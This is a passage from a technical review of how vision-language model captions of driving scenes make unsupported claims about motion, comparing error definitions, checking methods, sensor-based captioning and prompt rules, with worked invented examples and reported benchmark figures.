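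### Three rules for what counts as an error

*Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) presents SHEEP, a benchmark of 20,000 answers to questions about images. Five VLMs produced most of the answers. Another 1,600 contain deliberate mistakes. People wrote 400 of these, and the rest are machine translations of those 400 into three more languages, which people checked and corrected. Three annotators marked the errors in each answer. They had to treat any factual claim that could not be verified from the image as a hallucination, but leave expressions of uncertainty such as "it looks like" unmarked.

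Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026), in *Commit2Drive*, looked for contradictions instead. They sampled 600 driving-simulator frames from the validation set and checked the sentences that state a driving decision, such as slowing down. A VLM received six camera images and a list of facts from the simulator, and flagged any sentence that contradicted the scene or the car's motion. This test does not count a claim as a contradiction if neither the images nor the facts settle it.

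The VLM flagged contradictions in 62.5% of the original sentences and 26.7% of the new ones, which Zhang and colleagues generated from the car's recorded path over the next 3 s. The new sentences should therefore always have matched the motion, so much of the 26.7% is probably due to the VLM's own error or a different threshold for how much a car must slow before "slow down" is true.

*Distorted or Fabricated?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of hallucination in video models, sorts errors by whether the video contains evidence for the claim. In its example, a model outputs "The person is STANDING UP." The error is a "dynamic distortion" if the video shows the person moving between sitting and standing but the model misdescribes the movement, for instance by reversing it. It is "content fabrication" if the video shows no such movement. A single photograph never shows the movement,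 so under this rule "standing up" would always be a fabrication, even if the person was getting up.

The frame described at the start shows a grey hatchback 20 m ahead with its brake lights on, and nothing in the frame is blurred. The rules give different results for this invented caption of it: "The grey hatchback ahead is braking, with its brake lights on, and may turn left."

| Claim | Mickus and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues, no speed record | Huang and colleagues |
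|---|---|---|---|
| There is a grey hatchback ahead | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Its brake lights are on | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| It is losing speed | Error | No error | Fabrication |
| It may turn left | No error, because hedged | No error | Fabrication |
| Errors | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

The last column shows the results of applying the survey's rule literally. The rule has no exception for hedged claims, though anyone applying it could reasonably add one. Elsewhere in the survey, Huang and colleagues define a hallucination as output that contradicts the video, and by that definition the column would have no errors.

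A speed record would change the middle column. "Losing speed" would be a contradiction if the record showed the hatchback standing still, and correct if it showed the car slowing. The SHEEP rule counts the claim as an error either way, because the image cannot verify it. That rule seems the most suitable for someone who has the caption but not the picture and needs to know what was visible to the model. But it gives a lucky guess and a false claim the same label.

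### From caption to propositions and back

A long caption mixes good claims with bad ones, so many checkers split it up first. CapMAS, which Lee and colleagues published in 2025, is one of these. Jain, Barkur and colleagues (2026), in *A Glance Is All You Need*, used it as a baseline and printed its prompts. It has five steps:

1. A VLM writes five captions of the image, each in response to a differently worded request for detail.
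2. A language model merges them into one caption with all the important details.
3. A language model splits the merged caption into simple propositions. "He is tall, thin, and pale" becomes three.
4. The VLM sees the image again with each proposition and the question "True or False?" The system calculates a score from the probabilities of the two answers and keeps the proposition if the score is below a set threshold.
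5. A language model receives the caption with a list of facts and a list of "non-facts", and removes the non-facts.

The second step can add motion claims before any checking begins. In the earlier invented example, the model writes "braking" in 40% of its captions for a frame and "stopped" in 35%. The chance that at least one of five captions contains "braking" is then 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, and the chance for "stopped" is 88%. The merged caption would usually have to include or reconcile both.

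The check did improve the captions overall. Jain and colleagues tested it on 400 images with very detailed human descriptions. In the table, precision is the share of a caption's propositions that GPT-4o judged to be true, and recall is the share of questions about the image that GPT-4o could answer from the caption alone. SimLoss, their own method, trains a model to retain more detail from the image and needs no checking afterwards.

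| Method | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Average length (words) | Time per image (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, unchecked | 78.8 | 60.0 | 348 | 8.7 |
| CapMAS | 84.7 | 60.0 | 190 | 115.3 |
| SimLoss | 84.9 | 59.9 | 115 | 5.8 |

Another passage in the paper gives CapMAS a precision of 76.6%, so between 15% and 23% of the propositions in its checked captions still failed. Some of the sentences left after checking were guesses that no photograph could confirm. CapMAS described a mountain view as "likely a popular hiking or nature-watching spot" and said a wooden box was probably for storing or displaying items.

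SimLoss captions also contain claims of this kind. The caption for a picture of a train loaded with cars includes "The train is stationary", which is a motion claim. A sharp photograph of a train rolling slowly past the platform could look the same. Jain and colleagues discuss how well the caption reproduces the lettering on the train, but they don't discuss this sentence.

GPT-4o may also have missed errors. It judged each proposition using both the image and the human description, so it could accept a claim that a car was braking because the description said so. Jain and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that language models used as judges accept about 96% of valid outputs but catch fewer than 25% of invalid ones. If 20 of 100 claims were unsupported, such a judge would flag about three of the 80 supported claims and fewer than five of the 20 unsupported ones. The measured error rate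 would be at most about 8%, instead of 20%.

### Why motion needs a third answer

The score in the fourth step of CapMAS is

h = −log(max(p_true − p_false, ε))

where p_true and p_false are the probabilities that the VLM gives to "True" and "False" as its first word, and ε is a tiny number that keeps the logarithm defined. A low score means the VLM is confident that the proposition is true. These are the scores for some invented probabilities:

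| Proposition | p_true | p_false | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| The brake lights are on | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| The camera car is moving | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| The car ahead is losing speed | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.61 |
| The traffic light is red (it is green) | 0.05 | 0.95 | Maximum |

The formula handles real uncertainty quite well. If a VLM gives the two answers similar probabilities, the claim gets a high score and the system removes it. The second row is a problem because the camera car is moving in about 83% of nuScenes frames, so 0.83 is a sensible estimate even without the picture. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would keep the claim. A threshold of 0.2 would remove it, but would also remove claims about plainly visible things if the VLM gave them a probability of only 0.9. If the picture showed a motorway, where nearly all cars are moving, the prior alone could make p_true 0.97, and no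 threshold could separate that claim from the one about the brake lights.

To check a caption, the VLM has to judge whether the picture shows that a claim is true. "True or False?" is only about whether the claim is true, and adding a third option, "cannot tell", makes the difference explicit. Given a sharp frame, a model could assign an 83% probability to the car moving and still correctly answer "cannot tell".

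Broadening the definition of "False" solves part of the problem. For a baseline called FeedQuill, Jain and colleagues instructed the judge to answer "TRUE" only if a proposition was clearly visible and correct, and "FALSE" if it was wrong or not visible. Given a sharp frame, a judge following this instruction would reject both "the car is slowing down" and "the car is not slowing down". This works for deleting claims, but anyone who read "FALSE" in the usual sense would conclude that the car was both slowing down and not slowing down. CapMAS has a similar problem in its last step, where the prompt states that the caption contains things that are not true. If "the car is losing speed" is on the list of non-facts, the language model could easily write that the car is keeping a steady speed, which the frame doesn't show either.

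Asking about both a claim and its opposite would also be a simple way to test the checker. If it answers "true" to either one when the frame can't settle the question, its answer must be based on something other than the picture. But a third option helps only if the model uses it, and Ahmed and colleagues found that models often answer as if they had evidence when they have none.

### Checking against a blind caption

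The choice of judge can matter more than the number of options. Kumar (2026), in *Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering*, compared judges on the same 40 claims, which a small language model had made in answer to 12 questions about an animated film. Five questions had a false premise, such as asking the colour of a car when the film has no car. Each claim cited a moment in the film, and each judge had to decide whether the frame at that moment supported the claim.

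Kumar first showed a VLM each claim with its frame and asked whether the image supported the claim. The VLM rejected none of the 40 claims. For the claim that the car was blue, it answered yes and repeated the claim.

In the second design, the VLM described the frame without seeing the claim, which Kumar calls blind captioning. A 3-billion-parameter language model then judged whether the description supported the claim. With a strict prompt, it rejected all 40 claims, in one case because the claim mentioned a squirrel and the description mentioned a "squirrel character". With a softer prompt that allowed paraphrase, it rejected none. Neither prompt would give a meaningful error rate for a set of captions.

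The third design kept the blind caption but replaced the judge with a small natural language inference model. Such a model is trained to decide whether one text entails another, contradicts it or is neutral, where "neutral" effectively means "cannot tell".

| Type of question | Entailed | Contradicted | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| False premise | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Start or end of the film | 6 | 0 | 1 |

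This judge rejected 11 of the 14 claims made in answer to false-premise questions, and the other three were true but evasive. Seven of the 11 were neutral, because a description of a frame without a car does not normally mention that there is no car. A judge that rejected only contradictions would have rejected only the other four. The test used only one film and small models, and one table in the paper gives a rejection rate of 68% where these counts give 30%. Still, the 0% and 100% from the two prompts are a good reason to test any judge on claims with known answers before trusting its error rate.

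A blind caption is less reliable for checking a motion claim than for checking a claim about a car that isn't there, because the VLM that writes it may share the captioner's prior. If it writes "a car is braking" on seeing lit brake lights, the inference model will find the claim entailed, even though both captions are guesses. If the VLM again writes "braking" for 40% of such frames, the check would pass the unsupported claim 40% of the time. Kumar's procedure also tries the sampled frames before and after, and accepts the claim if any of the three descriptions supports it. If the brake lights were lit in all three frames and the descriptions were independent, the claim would pass 78% of the time. Each description still covers only one frame, so the procedure never compares the car's position across frames.

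A blind caption limited to objects, positions and lit lamps would probably avoid this. The inference model would then have to classify whether "the brake lights are on" entails "the car is losing speed", and it might get that wrong too. Kumar did not test either step.

### Agreement between captions

Other methods generate several captions and accept what the captions have in common, without checking the image again. This assumes that a model's mistakes vary more than its correct observations.

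In *BetterCheck*, Mahawatta Dona, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025) had VLMs caption each of 500 images from the Waymo Open Dataset three times. The same model then checked every sentence against its other captions of that image, answering yes or no to whether each caption supported it. People had separately marked which sentences were correct.

| Model | Correct before the check (%) | Wrong sentences that passed (%) | Correct sentences rejected (%) | Correct after the check (%) |
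|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.6 | 59.1 | 8.6 | 99.7 |
| LLaVA | 85.6 | 74.9 | 11.2 | 89.0 |

The self-check removed about one in 12 of GPT-4o's correct sentences and barely improved its accuracy. It raised LLaVA's accuracy by 3.4 points but passed three-quarters of its wrong sentences. Mahawatta Dona and colleagues note that LLaVA kept adding fire hydrants and parking meters that were not there. Such a repeated error would appear in all three captions, so the captions would support each other. The paper also tested MiniCPM-V, but its self-check figures repeat those of an earlier test, probably because of a copying error.

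The prompt asked for sentences of the form "There are [object]", so the study provides no direct evidence about motion claims. But a model that habitually writes "driving" for any car on a road would pass this check, just as a model that habitually adds fire hydrants would.

*A Low-Rank Method for Vision Language Model Hallucination Mitigation in Autonomous Driving* compares captions from different models, which might at least have different habits. Three small VLMs captioned 300 nuScenes frames. For each frame, a text encoder turned every caption into a list of numbers, and these lists became the rows of a matrix M. The method splits the matrix into two parts,

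M = R + E

where R is a simplified version that keeps the patterns shared by most rows, enough to account for 95% of the variation, and E is what remains. A caption's score is the length of its row in E. The caption with the lowest score is the closest to the consensus, and the method selects it.

The selected caption was free of hallucination 87% of the time, compared with 71% to 80% for single captions. When all the captions came from one model, the figure was only 73% to 81%, so using different models clearly helped. But the labels used to judge success covered only whether objects existed, what they looked like and where they were, not whether a car described as driving was moving.

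The paper prints ten captions for one of these frames. Three describe vehicles driving or travelling along the road, and five describe a person walking. The caption closest to the consensus is one of those with a person walking. The three with moving vehicles ranked third, seventh and last, so the ranking did not consistently favour or penalise this claim.

The scores also change with wording that doesn't affect accuracy. Two of the captions are identical except that one describes "a street" and the other "a street scene", yet they score 0.058 and 0.086 and rank second and fifth. Because one such word can move a caption three places, a low score is weak evidence for any particular claim in the caption.

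Agreement methods can fail when models share the same prior and therefore make the same unsupported claim. *A Low-Rank Method for Vision Language Model Hallucination Mitigation in Autonomous Driving* states that its method cannot correct a hallucinated object when all the models hallucinate it. Earlier results suggest that this could happen often with motion. Seven of the ten models in Winter and colleagues' study answered "stopped" for nearly every frame. All six video models in Sreeram, Aasi and colleagues' study answered "forward" when a car was reversing, so a vote among them would have unanimously chosen the wrong direction.

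Disagreement between models can still be a reason to check a claim. The same six models split over clips of a car slowing down, and the majority was wrong. They were answering set questions, and free captions may vary more because they can leave motion out. Even so, comparing answers seems to work best for catching occasional slips, such as naming the wrong colour for a car, and poorly for catching a guess that most models would make. The same applies to human captions, as with the photograph that four of five crowdworkers assumed was taken at work.

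### How well detectors find errors about motion

Chen, Mahmood and Dras (2026), in *Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?*, tested detectors on their benchmark VidHalLoc, which has 2,000 pairs of statements about videos. The statements in each pair are identical except for one detail, which is true in one and false in the other. A detector must accept the true statement and reject the false one, and guessing at random on each statement would get 25% of pairs right. Some of the false details are static, such as the type, number, colour or position of objects. Others are dynamic and concern actions, the order of events or camera movements.

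The evaluation used 800 of the pairs to test four dedicated detectors and general models prompted to act as judges. The general models' scores below are derived from the overall results and differences that the paper reports.

| Method | Static details, both right (%) | Dynamic details, both right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| EMScore | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| PAC-S | 10.0 | 2.7 |
| Owl-Con | 42.4 | 17.7 |
| FIFA | 42.4 | 21.7 |
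| GPT-5 | 87.4 | 66.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 89.4 | 67.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 93.6 | 67.0 |

All the metrics did worse on dynamic details than on static ones. EMScore and PAC-S measure how similar a text is to the video as a whole, and two statements that differ only in "before" and "after" are almost equally similar to it. FIFA works more like CapMAS, splitting a text into simple facts and checking each one. It gave the true and false statements the same score in 45.3% of the dynamic pairs, compared with 17.4% of the static ones.

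The detectors look somewhat better if they only have to rank the two statements. FIFA scored the true statement higher in 63.7% of dynamic pairs, counting ties as half. But someone checking a caption has only one statement and needs a yes or no, so the scores in the table are closer to how the detectors would perform in practice.

The general models were far better, and newer ones may be better still. But even Gemini-3-Flash got both statements right for only 55.8% of the action pairs in the captioning part of the test. VidHalLoc is also easier than checking photographs in one respect, because the video either supports or contradicts every statement. Chen and colleagues excluded claims about causes and intentions. A detector could therefore score 100% and still accept unsupported claims, such as "the driver intends to turn" for every car near a junction.

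### An annotation sheet for motion claims

People can check a few hundred captions this way by hand, which would be enough to estimate a rate and test an automatic judge. They need to split each caption into claims before judging it. In one SHEEP example, all three annotators found errors in a reply about what a black sheep was doing, but their error counts differed because one marked four passages, another marked two, and the third marked the whole reply.

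When splitting a caption into claims, it also helps to separate states from events. Under VidHalLoc's guidelines, wrongly saying that a door is open is an attribute error, while wrongly saying that a man is opening it is an action error. For a vehicle on the road, "its brake lights are lit" describes a state and "it is slowing down" describes an event.

The sheet below is for a second invented caption of the same frame, the one with the hatchback and the green light: "A grey hatchback with lit brake lights is slowing down at a red light. We are closing in on it, and it may turn left."

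| Claim | Cue in the frame | Verdict | Stated as |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a grey hatchback ahead | The car | Supported | Fact |
| Its brake lights are lit | Red lamps, brightly lit | Supported | Fact |
| It is slowing down | Lit brake lights, which also fit a standing car | Cannot tell | Fact |
| The traffic light is red | The light is green | Contradicted | Fact |
| The camera car is closing in on it | None, as the frame is sharp | Cannot tell | Fact |
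| The hatchback may turn left | None | Cannot tell | Guess |

The annotator fills in the cue before the verdict, writing "none" if the frame doesn't contain one. This makes it harder to accept "slowing down" just because it sounds right. If two annotators disagree, the cue column shows whether they saw different things or interpreted the same cue differently. The verdict depends only on the frame. Any speed record belongs in a separate column, and a claim the frame doesn't support is still marked unsupported even if the record confirms it.

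Readers can then apply whichever error rule they prefer. Under the SHEEP rule, three of the caption's six claims are errors, because two unsupported claims are stated as fact and the colour of the light is wrong. If only contradictions count, the colour is the only error. The frame supports none of the three motion claims, and only the last is worded as a guess.

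## Supplying the motion from sensors and further frames

Whether a motion claim is supported depends on the input, so one remedy is to add the missing measurements. Suppose the ego vehicle is following the grey hatchback at a steady 10 m/s, and a laser scanner measures the gap *d* between them every half second. The hatchback's speed is

v_ahead = v_ego + Δd / Δt

If the gap is 20.0 m, then 19.0 m, then 17.5 m, the hatchback was moving at 8 m/s over the first interval and 7 m/s over the second. It is therefore slowing at about 2 m/s², and a caption can include this. The calculation needs the ego vehicle's speed because the gap would also shrink if the ego vehicle sped up behind a car moving at constant speed.

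### From laser tracks to sentences

In *Temporal Object Captioning for Street Scene Videos from LiDAR Tracks*, Gopinathan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) generated captions from such measurements without human annotators. They used the ego vehicle's speed and turning rate to cut each recording into clips in which it does one thing, such as decelerating while steering left. In each clip, they used a detector and a tracker to follow the moving road users in the laser scans. They then applied fixed thresholds to give each road user a lane tag and a motion tag (approaching, moving away, keeping a constant distance, or stationary). The procedure covers vehicles up to 40 m ahead and pedestrians up to 30 m.

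Repeated tags are merged, and each remaining tag fills in a sentence template. A car tagged "host" (in the ego vehicle's lane) and "away" becomes "A car, traveling on the host lane, is moving away from the host." If the ego vehicle is standing still and the gap shrinks, the caption describes the other vehicle as approaching. If the ego vehicle is moving, the caption describes only the distance as reducing, since either vehicle could be responsible. The hatchback would get this second wording. No caption could describe it as braking, because the tags for other road users do not include changes of speed.

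Gopinathan and colleagues trained SwinBERT, a video captioning model, on about 50,000 clips with one-sentence captions. It received eight frames from the front camera and no laser data, and learned by filling in hidden words in the captions. They did not train it on the captions about the ego vehicle's acceleration and braking.

| Test clips | SwinBERT, BLEU-4 | Best of three general models, BLEU-4 |
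|---|---|---|
| Same collection as the training clips | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Waymo | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| nuScenes | 0.43 | 0.13 |

The general models had never seen the templates, although they only had to pick a caption from a list. BLEU-4 also penalizes motion errors only lightly here, because template sentences share so many words. If the correct caption describes a car in the ego vehicle's lane as maintaining a constant distance from the host, the "moving away" sentence above still scores about 0.57.

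A second test looked at reliance on static cues. For each clip, the researchers found the clips that the model represented most similarly and measured how well their captions matched. They then repeated the search without clips recorded around the same time, which tend to show the same street. The Visual Bias Measure is the percentage by which the match gets worse:

VBM = 100 × (B − C) / B

where B is the BLEU-4 score with all clips allowed and C is the score without the nearby ones. SwinBERT had the lowest VBM on all three datasets, so it depended least on familiar surroundings. But the captions also name the type of road user and the lane, both of which a single frame can show. A model that recognised only those, and ignored motion, could have a low VBM too. Testing SwinBERT with eight copies of one frame would have separated the two explanations.

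### Measuring first and reasoning afterwards

Many dashcam recordings come without laser scans or speed records. *iFinder* (Yao, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) estimates the measurements from the video itself. Separate vision programs track the camera's position, follow each object, and estimate its distance, lane and orientation. The results go into a structured text file, along with a description of the scene and a video model's first answer to a question about the video. The video model is VideoLLaMA2. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, then answers the question from this file, after being told that the first answer may be wrong.

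In one example, VideoLLaMA2 blamed an accident on a "decelerated vehicle", and iFinder corrected this because the file showed the ego vehicle closing in rapidly. On MM-AU, where the system has to choose the cause of an accident from five options, iFinder scored 63.4%, compared with 52.9% for VideoLLaMA2 alone. Removing parts of the system shows where the gain came from:

| Version | Accuracy on MM-AU (%) |
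|---|---|
| Full system | 63.4 |
| Without ego motion | 62.4 |
| Without distances | 60.6 |
| Without object orientation | 58.8 |
| Without scene description | 57.8 |
| With only 0.7% of detected objects | 58.3 |
| VideoLLaMA2 alone | 52.9 |

Ego motion contributed only about one point. The system kept half of its gain even with almost every tracked object gone, so much of the improvement must come from something other than measured motion, such as the scene description or GPT-4o-mini's own reasoning. MM-AU is also a weak test of motion, since Korkut and colleagues found that VLMs did no worse on it without the video. The gains elsewhere were smaller, with iFinder scoring 50.9% on SUTD-TrafficQA and VideoLLaMA2 scoring 47.5%.

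The ego-motion module may have contributed little because its output is coarse. The output shows whether the car is moving or stopped and whether it is turning, but not whether it is braking. The module counts the car as stopped when its estimated speed is below the standard deviation of all the speeds in the video. If a car slowed steadily from 54 km/h to a halt, this rule would call it stopped from about 16 km/h downwards. The rule could also call a car moving when it was parked for the whole video. If the car's estimated position jittered at random in three dimensions, over 90% of the apparent speeds would exceed their own standard deviation.

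With recorded positions, the rules can be more detailed. Cannons, Alvar and colleagues (*From Segments to Scenes*, 2025) converted the ego vehicle's logged positions in nuScenes into a short text label for each five-second segment, and gave a VLM the labels along with the frames. This method and another that uses only the video raised average accuracy on their benchmark by up to 17.7%. The rules check for turns before changes of speed, so a car that brakes while turning left is labelled only as turning left. The labels also leave out all other vehicles, although 46% of the benchmark's questions are about them.

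### Measured and guessed motion in the same captions

In *OctoSense*, Bisulco, Wang and colleagues (2026) released 59 hours of driving data. To let people search the recordings in ordinary language, they used Gemma 4 to caption every five-second window, producing roughly 42,000 captions. For each caption, they gave the model three frames about 2.5 s apart and a sentence of telemetry with the ego vehicle's speed, turning, distance travelled and the time of day. They prompted the model to end with the ego vehicle's motion, taken from the telemetry "if provided, otherwise inferred from how the scene changes", and suggested terms including "accelerating" and "decelerating".

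A single caption can therefore mix sources, as in this invented example:

| Part of the caption | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| "A silver van ahead is slowing" | A guess from three frames |
| "the camera car is moving at 30 km/h" | Telemetry |
| "and decelerating" | Telemetry only if it shows the speed changing; otherwise a guess |

Bisulco and colleagues describe adding telemetry to every prompt, so the model may rarely have had to infer the ego vehicle's motion. But the prompt includes no instruction to mark inferred statements. Suppose telemetry were missing for a tenth of the windows, and that captions about ego motion were right 98% of the time with it and 50% without it. About 7% of the captions would then be wrong, and nearly three-quarters of the errors would be in that tenth, but a user could not tell which captions were written without telemetry. In a search tool, these errors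 would produce a few irrelevant results. If someone later trained a model on the captions, it would learn from the guesses as well as the measurements.

*Impromptu VLA* (2025), a driving dataset, includes some questions that supply motion data and others that don't. One type gives the model the positions and velocities of nearby objects. Another gives it a single front-camera image and asks for a description that includes the "movements of vehicles and pedestrians". In the example answer, a stray dog is crossing from left to right and an auto-rickshaw is moving in the same direction as the ego vehicle. The dog's pose might support the claim that it is crossing, but a single image without motion blur would not show whether the auto-rickshaw is moving.

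*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) uses an annotation prompt that separates image evidence from motion data. The annotating model receives a camera image, a plot of the car's path and a chart of its speed. It must describe the scene from the camera image alone, and may cite the path and speed only in the fields that explain the car's steering and speed. Anyone who trains a single-image model on these annotations can drop those fields. The separation isn't perfect, because the path is usually drawn on the camera image too and could influence the scene description.

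### Deciding whether a car is parked

Earlier frames can replace some sensors. Wu and Luo (2025), in *Enhancing Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving through Task-Specific Prompting and Spatial Reasoning*, gave Qwen2.5-VL-72B the current frame and usually two earlier ones, and told it to decide between "parked" and "moving" by comparing an object's position across them. In their worked example, a dark sedan stays in the same place relative to a fence in all three frames, so the answer is "parked". The fence serves as a reference point because a parked car shifts within the image when the ego vehicle moves. The comparison shows only that the sedan stood still, as a car waiting at a red light would. The answer "parked" also depends on the sedan being in a parking area.

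Wu and Luo chose earlier frames to suit each type of question, because irrelevant ones could distract the model. Adding these frames raised the average score over seven types of driving question from 58.96 to 60.32. Accuracy on multiple-choice perception questions rose from 93.9% to 99.0%, which is consistent with five more correct answers out of 98. Wu and Luo did not test the parked-or-moving rule separately, so its effect is unknown. Prompting the model to consider several possible outcomes before answering raised the average more, by 9.3 points.

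### Wrong, costly and missing measurements

Sensor data can be wrong, and a model may repeat the error with confidence, as Winter and colleagues found when they put false speeds in the prompt. Even accurate readings can mislead if matched to the wrong frame. A car braking from 36 km/h at 5 m/s² stops in two seconds. If its speed record lagged the camera by one second, the caption for the moment it stopped would give its speed as 18 km/h.

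Such faults are common enough to need checking. Bisulco and colleagues recorded 75 hours of data but kept only 59 after removing parts with missing laser data, corrupted timestamps or other losses. Cold weather had corrupted most of the event camera's timestamps in more than five hours of recordings, which they discovered only when they tried to synchronise the sensors.

Extra measurements also take time to process. The five iFinder modules with published timings take a total of 210 s per video, excluding camera tracking and the language models. Yao and colleagues intended the system for analysis after the event, where the delay matters less. For systems that must respond quickly, a few numbers may be a better choice than more images. *LightEMMA* (2025), a test of VLMs as driving planners, found that past frames brought negligible gains and substantially increased time and cost. It instead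 supplied the last three seconds of speed and steering as text.

These methods don't help with an archive that holds only stills. If the stills came from videos, as the BDD100K frames did, someone could go back to the original clip. Otherwise the missing motion can't be recovered, and estimating a speed from the photograph, as the DHPR workers did, only adds another guess.

### Captions written with sensors for models without them

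Captions based on sensor data can be correct and still be poor training data for a model that will see only the photograph. Suppose a training set has 1,000 sharp frames that look alike, each showing a car ahead with lit brake lights. Captions based on speed records correctly describe 600 of these cars as slowing and 400 as stationary. A single-image model can learn at most that "slowing" has a probability of 60%. If it always writes the most likely word, it will describe all 1,000 cars as slowing and be wrong about 400, even though every training caption was correct.

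The nearest example in driving is the CoVLA dataset. Arai, Miwa and colleagues (2024) generated its captions from the ego vehicle's measured speed, acceleration and path, with radar and camera data for the vehicle in front. A video model then added details from three-second windows. But CoVLA-Agent, the model they trained on these captions, received only one frame and the current speed, so it had to write whether the car was accelerating or turning without the measured acceleration or path.

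CoVLA-Agent also predicted the car's path over the next three seconds. Its average position error was 0.96 m with its own captions and 0.81 m with the correct ones. Arai and colleagues looked for words that appeared in only one of the two captions for a frame. The average path error was largest when that word was "deceleration" (2.24 m), followed by "left" (2.04 m) and "acceleration" (1.83 m). Arai and colleagues attribute the problem largely to the difficulty of estimating intention from a single frame. At one junction, the model wrote "turning right" and predicted a right turn, but the car went straight.

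These figures suggest that CoVLA-Agent had trouble with motion words, but they don't measure how often it invented motion. The word counts combine cases where the model added "deceleration" with cases where it left the word out. There was also no comparison with a model trained on captions without motion. No driving study appears to have made that comparison, so it is still unknown how much sensor-based captions increase unsupported motion claims about stills.

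The caption writer may also have seen frames from after the moment being described. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which presents a driving model that writes out its reasoning, criticises datasets whose labellers saw the whole clip and explained the car's actions by events that had not happened yet. Its own labelling procedure first identifies the moment of decision, then avoids citing causes from later frames.

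Better evidence of the effect comes from radiology. Radiologists often compare an X-ray with an earlier one and write that something is "unchanged" or "new". *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) points out that such statements are appropriate for the radiologist but become hallucinations when a model learns to write them without the earlier images. Both "unchanged" and "slowing down" compare the present with a moment that the picture does not show.

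*Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023) found that 43.0% of the reports written by a model referred to earlier examinations that it had no access to. Deleting sentences with such references from the training reports and retraining the model reduced the false references by 99.8%, to fewer than one report in 1,000 if the figure refers to the share of reports. This is strong evidence that the training text caused them. However, the same program found the sentences to delete and counted the remaining errors, so it would have missed any wording it did not recognise.

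Deleting whole sentences also lowered the model's score for identifying medical findings by 4.0%. *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors* (Ramesh, 2022) tried gentler edits, using one language model to rewrite the reports and another to remove individual words. The retrained system did better on clinical measures than earlier systems.

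Road captions would be harder to clean because a frame can support some motion claims based on sensors. A model can learn to connect "moving" with the clear blur of a crossing car, but has nothing to connect the word with if the frame is sharp. *ViCuR* (2026) makes a similar distinction for distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model. It holds that extra information given to the teacher is most useful when it rests on evidence the student will still have later. *DAPD* (2026) found that a teacher with information the student lacks can encourage confident predictions without the information to support them. Neither paper tested road captions, but applying the same distinction would mean checking each motion word against its frame, since searching for "moving" and deleting every match would remove the supported claims too.

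## Instructing and training models to leave motion out or say it is unknown

Without a sensor reading or a second frame, developers can only change what the model writes. The caption can leave motion out, mark it as a guess or say that it cannot be determined from the frame. Developers have put all three kinds of rules into their prompts, mostly without testing whether they work.

### Caption rules in use

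*HelloWorld* (2026) describes a driving world model, a system that generates video of a drive along a prescribed path. To caption the training clips, the developers gave the VLM Qwen3.6-plus three frames from each clip and had it write six captions: short, medium and long, each with and without the ego vehicle's behaviour. The first stage of training uses only the captions that leave out this behaviour. The system receives the camera's path as a separate input, so the text does not need to describe the ego vehicle's motion. This omission applies only to the ego vehicle, not to other vehicles, and the developers adopted it as part of data preparation, not as an experiment.

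In *Benchmarking Single-Factor Physical Video-to-Audio Generation*, Li, Gururani and colleagues (2026) needed detailed captions of silent videos to train a model that generates matching sound. Their prompt allows at most two cautious inferences per caption, each backed by at least two visual cues. One example is "likely steel", based on sharp reflections and no visible flexing. The captioner has to omit any inference with less support.

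A later step partly undoes this caution. Another language model merges the visual caption with a caption of the soundtrack, and its prompt bans "likely", "probably" and "appears". The model should make uncertain details more generic or drop them, but it could instead delete the word "likely" and keep the detail. One finished caption says that a second horn blast confirms a second locomotive, although one locomotive can sound its horn twice. The sound model trained on captions of this kind scored 0.306 for physically correct sound, compared with 0.226 for the original model, but that comparison does not isolate the effect of the two-cue rule.

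In *Robusto-2*, Cespedes, Chincha and colleagues (2026) compared the answers of ten VLMs and 20 people to questions about dashcam clips from Lima and New York. They told the models to avoid guessing and to say when the frames do not determine an answer. For ratings from 1 to 10, however, the same prompt also requires exactly one number from the list, which leaves no way to decline. Another question, "Why is the vehicle braking?", assumes the motion. The study measures agreement among respondents, not accuracy, so it cannot show whether the instruction reduced guessing.

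The table applies the three rules to an invented caption for the frame with the grey hatchback, the lit brake lights and the green traffic light: "The grey hatchback ahead is braking as we approach the intersection."

| Rule | Rewritten caption | What the reader loses |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the ego vehicle's behaviour (*HelloWorld*) | "The grey hatchback ahead is braking near an intersection." | The camera car's approach |
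| Two cues for each inference (Li and colleagues) | "A grey hatchback with lit brake lights is ahead, near an intersection." | Both motion claims |
| State what is unknown (Cespedes and colleagues) | "A grey hatchback with lit brake lights is ahead, near an intersection. The frame does not show whether either car is moving." | Both motion claims, and brevity |

Leaving out the ego vehicle's behaviour does not remove the unsupported "braking". The result of the two-cue rule depends on what counts as a cue. Lit brake lights are one, but a captioner might count the junction as another, since cars often slow down there, and write "likely slowing". Both cues fit a car standing in a queue just as well, so the number of cues is a poor measure of how strong the evidence is. Only the last caption tells a reader without the picture that the motion is unknown. With the caption above it, the reader might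 assume that the captioner didn't think the motion worth mentioning.

### What an instruction can do

Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, tested an instruction to refuse if the image has too little evidence or the answer is uncertain. They gave three VLMs 900 questions, first without the instruction and then with it. The questions could not be answered from the accompanying images, because context was missing or because the question was vague, subjective or based on a false premise. A language model classified the replies. The table gives the share of questions that each VLM refused to answer.

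| Model | No instruction (%) | Instruction before the question (%) | Instruction after the question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9 | 40.9 | 33.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6 | 65.4 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7 | 65.0 | 79.9 |

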